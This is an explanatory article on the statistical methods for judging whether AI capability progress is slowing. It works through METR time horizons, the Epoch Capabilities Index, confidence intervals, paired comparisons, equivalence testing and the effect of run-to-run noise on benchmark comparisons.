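# Detecting a slowdown in AI progress from noisy capability data

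## What a claim of slowdown asserts, and what the data look like

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive models the same tests and comparing the scores. A *frontier model* is one that scored higher than every earlier model. The scores of frontier models on one measure, ordered by release date, form a *capability series*. A *slowdown* is a lasting fall in the rate at which such a series rises, and a *plateau* is the extreme case, in which the rate drops to about zero. Detecting either is a statistical problem because the series are short and the scores have large random errors.

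Most published analyses so far have looked for a speed-up rather than a slowdown, and they have usually found a speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The same statistical tools can be used to test for a slowdown.

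### The two main series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, a measure that METR publishes for AI models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works. METR's data from early 2026 contained 15 frontier models. The chart ended in May 2026, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,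 Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. The research group Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, and leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between models are meaningful. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, started with 149 models spanning four years and kept only the 17 that set a new record.

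### Four different claims

"AI is slowing down" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

A claim of slowdown can mean that the latest model is no better than the last. Testing this requires both models' scores and the error on the difference between them. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), seven weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had set the previous record of 161.71. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.33 to 165.76. The gain of 0.77 points is small compared with that error, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the newer model is better.

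Or it can mean that the latest model is better, but by less than the trend predicted. For that one needs a fitted trend and an allowance for how far models normally scatter around it. Epoch's line through 13 record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) rises by 14 points a year. Over the 47 days between the two releases that comes to 1.8 points, more than twice the actual gain. Yet the line stood at 161.95 on the day Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5 was slightly *above* trend. GPT-5.5 Pro had simply been further above it. A commentator could truthfully have called the same release a small step or a model on schedule. (The fit includes Fable 5 itself, which makes the comparison a little too kind.)

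A third reading is that the rate of progress has fallen. Testing this requires enough releases on both sides of some date to estimate two slopes. Epoch did this for a speed-up in December 2025 and found 8.3 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. A slowdown would give a ratio below 1. A single release can't establish a slowdown, however poor it is. Progress can also slow without any release looking poor, because the gaps between records can lengthen even if each new record is a respectable improvement.

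The strongest claim is that progress is nearing a ceiling. A fall in the rate is not enough to show this, because progress can continue at a slower pace for years. The data have to bend far enough to show where the limit is. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve to its horizons because such a curve looks like an exponential before the bend, and small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data must also show a limit in the models' capability, not just in the test. Scores on one benchmark flatten as they approach 100% even if the models keep improving, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that such flattening does not prove that AI is hitting a wall.

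The year after GPT-4 shows how mixing up these claims can lead to a serious error. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scores 126.19 on the ECI. No model beat it until Claude 3 Opus, which came out almost twelve months later, at the end of February 2024, and scores 126.51, a third of a point higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this period GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. During that year, it was defensible to say that new models were no better than the last, but badly wrong to say that progress was nearing a ceiling, since by June 2026 the top score was 36 points higher.

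### Where the noise comes from

Any test is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in METR's original suite that take people between one and four hours, the range the frontier moved through for most of 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to still only 31. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

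This kind of error affects trends less than levels, because every model faces the same tasks. If the suite is too easy, all the horizons come out too long. A reply from METR's side to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* concedes that the intervals are wide but holds that differences between models are generally significant. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself.

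Results also vary between runs, since the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. More runs improve the estimate only for the mixed third, and they can't make up for tasks missing from the test set.

The scarcity of releases is the hardest of the three problems to fix. METR can write more tasks and pay for more runs, but it cannot make companies release more frontier models. It also does not measure every model they release. In spring 2026, its list of models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Even with a perfect test, an analyst would have only about fifteen data points to judge whether the trend line has bent.

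### The statistical terms, with one example

Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a newer one answers 66. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that random error. For a score of 60% it is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 4.9 percentage points. For the gap between the two models it is 6.8 points, if their errors are independent. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95% *confidence interval*, a range built by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For the 6-point gain, the interval runs from −7 to +19 points.

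A *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test rejects only if the data clearly contradict it. If the null is "no gain", it implies a gap of zero, which lies inside the interval, so the test does not reject it. That result means little without the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. If the newer model were truly 10 points better, a test of 100 questions would detect the gain only about a third of the time, and a test of 400 questions would detect it about 85% of the time.

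There is no simple formula for the standard error of something like the slope of a line through record-setting models, so analysts use the *bootstrap*. They draw a new data set of the same size from the original, at random and with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They rerun the whole analysis on the new data set, and repeat both steps hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the results is an estimate of the error. When Epoch AI bootstrapped its models, identifying the record-setters again in each new data set, the 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one.

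### Who has to prove what

If the trend had predicted a gain of 10 points between the two models with 60 and 66 correct answers, the interval from −7 to +19 would contain both zero and the predicted gain. A sceptic whose null hypothesis is "no gain" would report no significant progress, while an optimist whose null is "the trend continues" would report no significant departure from the trend. Both would have analysed the same answers correctly. The choice of null hypothesis decides which side bears the burden of proof, and when power is low, that side usually fails to meet it.

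Claude 3 Opus was a real case of this. Its gain of 0.3 points over GPT-4 was far too small to reject "no gain". Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, which rises by 6 points a year, stood at about 129 that week, well above the model's 126.5. But the 90% *prediction interval*, the range in which the next model on the line should fall nine times out of ten, ran from 123.5 to 135. So the score was compatible with stagnation and also with steady progress. (Nobody had that line at the time: Epoch fitted it in 2026, to releases up to February 2025.)

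Failing to reject a hypothesis, whether "the trend continues" or "no gain", does not show that it is true. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of its four measures. On the fourth, an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggested that this may be because recent training had not focused on that kind of task, but it also noted that it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, and so "limited statistical power to detect a break".

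An interval for the change in slope is more informative than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1, which excludes both an unchanged trend (a ratio of 1) and a slowdown (a ratio below 1). If the interval had been 0.5 to 1.3, the test would not have rejected an unchanged trend, but the data would also have been consistent with progress slowing to half its earlier rate.

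### Slower on which scale?

Whether a series is slowing depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, going from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours. Plotted in hours, the curve keeps getting steeper, because each gain is twice the previous one. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, the same series is a straight line.

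The two scales can even disagree about the direction of a change. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace. Suppose that the slower pace is METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year:

| | Fast year | Slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at start | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Horizon at end | 10 hours | 33 hours |
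| Doublings | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Hours gained | 9 | 23 |

In doublings, progress has nearly halved. In hours it has more than doubled.

The ECI behaves like the logarithmic scale. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in hours can describe the same models. Lewis calls the two charts essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and argues that neither axis measures capability in equal steps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6. Hours are an odd measure of capability, because on that scale this gain, made in two and a half months, would exceed all earlier progress combined.

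The usual remedy is to take logarithms, but this choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to slow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the METR figures that Epoch AI tabulates, the frontier crossed most of this stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 5 minutes, and October 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30. If models had improved at a constant rate in difficulty, growth in the horizon would then have appeared to slow. Instead, the horizon grew almost tenfold in the next 13 months, so a scale based on difficulty would probably show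 a sharper speed-up after 2024 than the logarithm of hours does.

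## Whether two models' scores really differ

The simplest claim of slowdown, that the newest model is no better than the last, rests on two scores from the same test. To judge whether the scores really differ, an analyst needs the number of questions as well as the two percentages and, ideally, a record of which questions each model got right.

### The error of a score and of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the method that later work mostly builds on or argues with. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool of questions from which the test was drawn. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

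√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A model that answers 24 of 30 questions correctly scores 80%. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, each way. The model's true level could easily be 70% or 90%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

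The larger pool that a test's questions are supposed to be drawn from is hypothetical, and assuming one is sometimes inappropriate. Wang (2025) remarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample was only one question. But a claim that AI is slowing down is about general ability, so it matters which questions happened to end up in the test.

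If two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. Suppose an older model scores 85% and a newer one 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The standard errors are 2.5 and 2.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 3 ± 6.7 points, which means the newer model could be anywhere from almost 4 points worse to almost 10 points better.

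Requiring that the two models' error bars not overlap is a stricter test. Here the bars extend 5.0 and 4.5 points, so they overlap until the gap between the scores exceeds 9.5 points, although a gap of 6.7 is already significant.

### How many questions a given gain takes

An estimated gain is significant at the usual level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gain of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. For 80% power the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the gain equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

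*n* = 2.8² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / gain²

To detect a real gain from 85% to 88% about 80% of the time, the test needs 7.85 × 0.233 / 0.03², or about 2,000 questions. With only 198 questions, it would detect that gain about 14% of the time. The smallest improvement on 85% that it would detect 80% of the time with 198 questions is 8.6 points.

Few tests hard enough to separate frontier models have anywhere near 2,000 questions, partly because expert-written questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists 500 for SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), about 300 for FrontierMath, 75 for MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and 15 for the AIME mathematics contest.

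### Comparing answers question by question

The two models usually answered the same questions, but the calculation so far treats their scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Sharing questions makes the comparison more precise, because some of the luck in a score comes from whether the test happened to include easy questions, and much of that luck cancels out when the scores are compared.

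Let *b* be the number of questions that only the newer model got right, and *c* the number that only the older one got right. The gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't contribute to the gain. What matters for the error is how often the models disagree. If the older model got 168 of the 198 questions right and the newer one 174, the gain is 6 questions however the answers line up, but the interval can be very different:

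| Only newer right | Only older right | Gain and 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 20 | 3.0 ± 6.7 |
| 15 | 9 | 3.0 ± 4.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.0 ± 2.4 |

The top row is close to what two independent models would produce. In the bottom row, the newer model got every question right that the older one did, plus six more, so the same 3-point gain is statistically significant.

The middle row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. When two scores have similar errors, pairing multiplies the squared error of their difference by one minus the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. This also halves the number of questions needed, from about 2,000 to about 1,000.

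A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as the error of a single score. It would be 1.4 times as large if the models were independent, so the finding implies a correlation near 0.5. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five small open models on four benchmarks. Pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to detect with 80% power on the benchmark used, including every gap of 2 points or less.

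Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions also assumes pairing. (Kotawala misreads Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired.) The advice comes from an example where 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gain. The example also assumes a score unaffected by randomness in the model's answers, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct option. No such score is available for a model that reasons at length and then gives one answer. Adding the answer noise from another of Miller's examples raises the requirement to about 3,900 questions, unless the analyst averages several runs.

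To test whether the gain is real, analysts commonly use McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The ratio (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) measures how far the split is from even. For 15 against 9 it is 1.22, which gives a *p-value* of 0.22, meaning that equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. With so few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which gives a p-value of 0.31. A compromise called mid-p gives the probability of the observed split half weight, and its p-value is 0.23. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that switches to the exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

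Using the exact version of the test instead of the approximate one seldom changes whether a gap is statistically significant, but it can. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two open models, with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. Only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold. A gap whose significance depends on the version used is weak evidence that the models differ.

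All of this requires the question-level results, but developers often publish only the totals. In that case, Wang's rule of thumb is to use the error of one score as the error of the difference. For 85% against 88% on 198 questions, that gives 2.5 points, close to the middle row of the table. The rule relies on a guess about the correlation, which may not hold for a model trained in a very different way.

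### Questions that come in groups

The formulas also assume that each question is drawn independently. Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If ten questions always had the same outcome, they would carry only as much information as one.

Miller's correction, the *clustered standard error*, adds a term to the squared standard error to account for related questions. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average, then sums the products and divides by *n*². If scores within a group rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the error for Anthropic's models roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000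 independent ones. The error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and grew by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

In a paired comparison, the difficulty of a passage that is hard for both models cancels out. Grouping matters only if the *gap* between the models differs from group to group. Kotawala checked this for the top ten models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For most neighbouring pairs, the correction for grouping was modest. But the 6.6-point gap between the models in fourth and fifth place came mainly from particular subjects, and the correction raised the number of questions needed to establish it from 432 to 13,621. The benchmark was too small to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbours without the correction, and six with it.

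Successive frontier models could easily have gaps of this kind. If a developer trains a new model heavily on mathematics and code, the gain will be large in a few subjects and small in the rest, so the average gain will depend on how many questions the test has on each subject.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

The intervals above use the *normal approximation*, which relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor on a short test and fails for scores near 100%. A bell curve is symmetric, but when a model scores close to 100%, its true level can be much further below that score than above it. Worse, the formula treats the observed score as the true one. A model that gets 30 out of 30 has *p*(1 − *p*) = 0, so its standard error is zero and its interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model whose true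 level is 97% would get a perfect score on such a test 40% of the time.

Three better intervals are also easy to compute. The Wilson interval contains every possible true level for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that level. The Clopper–Pearson interval does the same with exact probabilities. It contains the true level at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior belief, here that every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the results. The updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

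On a test of 30 questions the four methods give these 95% intervals, in per cent:

| Method | 24 right | 29 right | 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 65.7 to 94.3 | 90.2 to 103.1 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 62.7 to 90.5 | 83.3 to 99.4 | 88.6 to 100 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4 to 92.3 | 82.8 to 99.9 | 88.4 to 100 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 62.5 to 90.4 | 83.3 to 99.2 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

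For 29 right answers, the normal approximation gives a range that starts at 90% and extends above 100%, which is impossible. By the other three methods, the true level could be as low as 83%.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how much this matters. They drew 100 true levels at random, generated 200 tests for each level at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true level. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes they contained it less often. The bootstrap did not fix the problem. If all 30 answers are right, every resample also has 30 right answers, so the interval has zero width. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, and for comparing two models on a small test, the Bayesian one. They accept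 the normal approximation on tests with thousands of questions and deliberately name no cut-off.

The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true levels from a uniform distribution, which is exactly what the method assumes. Good average coverage was therefore to be expected. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the exercise with other distributions, the method generally did no worse than the normal approximation. However, an interval with good average coverage can still do badly at particular true levels.

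Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is the closest thing to a reply, because it examines those worst cases. Its simulations of tests with 15 to 100 questions support the Wilson interval for a single score. They also strengthen the case against the bootstrap, since none of its variants reached the promised coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even at 100 questions. But for comparing two models, Arawjo prefers an older frequentist method, the Bonett–Price interval, to the paired Bayesian method, because it had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives, and because the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. To calculate the Bonett–Price interval, one adds 1 to *b*, 1 to *c* and 2 to *n*, then uses the ordinary paired formula. For the 15–9 split on 198 questions, this gives 3.0 ± 5.0 points instead of 3.0 ± 4.8.

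Researchers disagree about what should replace the normal approximation on short tests, but with 200 or more questions, the choice makes little difference unless the scores are close to 100%. Kotawala found that with 500 questions, five versions of the paired test, including the bootstrap, all had false positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%.

Choosing a different confidence interval doesn't help when a benchmark has too few questions left for a newer model to improve on. Under the exact version of McNemar's test, a newer model needs at least six questions that it alone got right, even if it loses none, because a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Once a model has answered 25 of 30 questions correctly, only five remain, so no later model can beat it significantly on that benchmark.

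### Showing that a gain was small

A non-significant gain doesn't show that progress has stopped, because a test of 198 questions usually misses a real gain of 3 points. Showing that it has stopped requires ruling out any gain large enough to matter, which statisticians do with an *equivalence test*. The analyst sets a margin in advance, computes the confidence interval for the gain, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin, which is the same as using a 90% interval.

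When testing for a slowdown, a natural margin is the gain that the trend predicted, and only the upper end of the interval matters. Suppose two models each get 168 of 198 questions right and disagree on 24, with each model right on 12 of those. The measured gain is zero, its standard error is 2.5 points, and the 90% interval runs from −4.1 to +4.1. If the trend predicted a gain of 5 points, the whole interval lies below the prediction, and the results support the claim that the newer model fell short. If the trend predicted 3 points, the same results don't support that claim, because the interval includes 3.

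A model can improve and still fall short of the prediction, as when the interval for its gain runs from 1 to 4 points and the predicted gain was 5. A claim of "no progress" requires evidence that any gain falls within a margin too small to matter. The prediction is also an estimate, so a narrow miss on one test is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, worked out how many questions such a claim needs. Singh's subject is compression, in which developers shrink a model and then say that it performs as well as the original, but the arithmetic carries over. If *d* is the share of questions on which the two models disagree and *m* is the margin, then

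*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*²

With 12% disagreement, as in the example, and a margin of 3 points, the comparison needs about 820 questions if the true gain is zero. Any true gain must be subtracted from the margin. If progress has halved, so that the true gain is 1.5 points where the trend predicted 3, the remaining difference is 1.5 points. Detecting it takes about 3,300 questions, four times as many as showing that progress has stopped.

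The formula gives 80% power for the one-sided claim. Singh applies it to equivalence in both directions, where power is only about 60% because the estimate must stay clear of both ends of the margin. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula restores 80% power but requires nearly 40% more questions.

Claims of equivalence seldom meet this standard. Singh audited 16 public claims that a compressed model matches its original. None had a margin stated in advance, and none came with the question-level answers for the tasks it relied on, so outsiders could not run the test themselves.

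The margin needs a justification, because a wide one makes almost any two scores equivalent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to test whether eight models with similar results were equivalent, because a gap of 30 to 48 points separated them from another group of models. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, used 10 points to compare each model's scores in Korean and English. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. A 10-point margin may be sensible for checking a translation, but in an argument about slowdown, two frontier models would count as equivalent even if the newer one had improved as much as the trend predicted.

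### Checking many benchmarks at once

New models usually come with scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, and anyone looking for a slowdown can pick the one with the smallest gain. Suppose progress is exactly on trend and an analyst tests 20 independent benchmarks for a shortfall, each at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Corrections for multiple tests differ in strictness. If six benchmarks have p-values of 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40, five of them show a significant shortfall without correction. Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold is 0.0083 and only the smallest p-value passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two pass in this example. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less.

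The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It is designed to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the accepted results on average. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/6, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/6 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes, which here means four results. It suits a first search for benchmarks worth a closer look, but a headline claim that rests on one benchmark needs Holm's method.

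Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons. After correction for these comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it would have been significant on its own. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores and therefore had to treat them as independent. A paired test might well have found more of the gaps significant. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons with Bonferroni's method roughly doubles the number of questions each comparison needs.

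People also make the opposite mistake and count the benchmarks *without* a significant gain. Suppose a new model is truly 3 points better on each of ten tests like the 198-question one. With 14% power per test, one or two would show a significant gain, and a critic could report that the model failed to improve on eight or nine of the ten. Averaging the gains is much more informative. If the ten results are independent, the standard error of the average is 3.4/√10, or 1.1 points, so the average gain is 3 ± 2.1 points (95% confidence interval), and the same data would show that the model had improved.

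Averaging works this well only if the gains are similar. A model that gained 10 points on coding and lost 4 on everything else could also show an average gain, but the average would depend heavily on how many of the tests were coding tests. The spread of gains across benchmarks is then a separate source of error, and adding more questions to each test does not reduce it.

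## Variation between runs and between test set-ups

A model that takes the same test twice usually gets two different scores, and averaging several runs reduces this error. But averaging can't correct for a change in test conditions, such as different software around the model, and such a change can shift a score by more than the usual gap between two frontier models.

### What more runs can fix

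Suppose a model attempts each of *n* questions *K* times. Every question has a success rate, the share of attempts that the model would get right in the long run. The *between-question variance* measures how much these rates differ from one question to another. The *within-question variance* measures how unpredictable a single attempt is. For a question with success rate *x* it equals *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero if the model always or never succeeds and 0.25 if success is a coin toss. Taking the average of this over all questions, Miller gives the squared standard error of the score as

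(between-question variance + within-question variance / *K*) / *n*

Adding questions reduces both parts, but adding runs reduces only the within-question part. With a single run, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard error calculated for one run in the previous section already includes both.

METR describes GPT-5 as always solving about a third of tasks of around two hours, never solving another third, and sometimes solving the rest. If it solves that last third half the time, the between-question variance is 1/6 and the within-question variance is 1/12, because only the uncertain third contributes to it. Going from one run to METR's six lowers the total variance from 0.250 to 0.181, which cuts the standard error by only 15%. Unlimited runs would cut it by 18%. A single run on 38% more tasks would help as much as six runs on the original ones, with less than a quarter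 as many attempts.

More runs help much more in a comparison of two models on the same tasks. Suppose a newer model differs from GPT-5 only on the uncertain third, where it succeeds 70% of the time instead of 50%. Its true gain is 6.7 points. On 60 such tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per task | One model's score | Gain between the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
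| 6 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 1.2 |

With one run of each model, a measured gain of 6.7 points would be 1.3 standard errors and not significant. With six runs, it would be 2.8 standard errors. This example is favourable, since real models also differ in which tasks they always solve. But Wang found the same pattern in real data from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the error from the questions was typically less than half the error from the runs when comparing two models. If it were exactly half, using six runs instead of one would cut the standard error of the gain by 42%.

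Some testers make the opposite mistake and treat the spread between runs as the whole error. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for reporting such confidence intervals. The intervals show how much the score would vary if the model tried the same tasks again, but not how the model would do on other tasks of the same sort.

### How much scores vary between runs

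Scores on short mathematics tests vary the most between runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. They reported a standard deviation (the typical distance of one run from the average) of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because 30 independent questions can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points. In their table of repeated runs, a small DeepSeek model has a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the 30-question AIME 2024 and 0.3 points on MATH500.

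This noise was large enough to make models appear to improve when they had not. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics tests from training the DeepSeek model further. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests over several seeds, they found no significant improvement. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

Scores on longer tests vary less between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. They used two *scaffolds* (often called harnesses), the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times. For each combination, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the gap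 between the best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points.

They calculate that, if the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about nine runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. But these figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine runs can show that a model is better at these 500 repairs, which is a weaker claim than that it is better at software repair in general. For one of their models, DeepSWE-preview, run-to-run variation (a standard deviation of 1.5 points) accounts for about half the variance of a single score, and the choice of tasks accounts for the rest.

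Small differences early in an attempt can decide its outcome. In one case, two runs of the same model produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one run looked in a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Over five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on about 37% of them, close to the third of tasks whose outcome was uncertain in METR's description of GPT-5.

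Both of those runs were at a *temperature* of zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next token. In theory, such runs should be identical, but they can differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process at once (the batch size). One changed token then changes everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 settings that varied in the type and number of processors and the batch size. Accuracy on AIME 2024 differed by up to 9% between these settings, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

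Even if temperature zero removed the randomness, Miller advises against using it for that purpose. Suppose a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and that, at temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer. It then answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the average score. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

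When a test has only one task, noise can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing of agent and model 52 times. Replacing a model with a larger one from the same family improved the average result by slightly less than one run-to-run standard deviation. The improvement was real, at about seven standard errors, but a comparison of one run of each model would have favored the smaller one 28% of the time.

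### Shifts that do not average out

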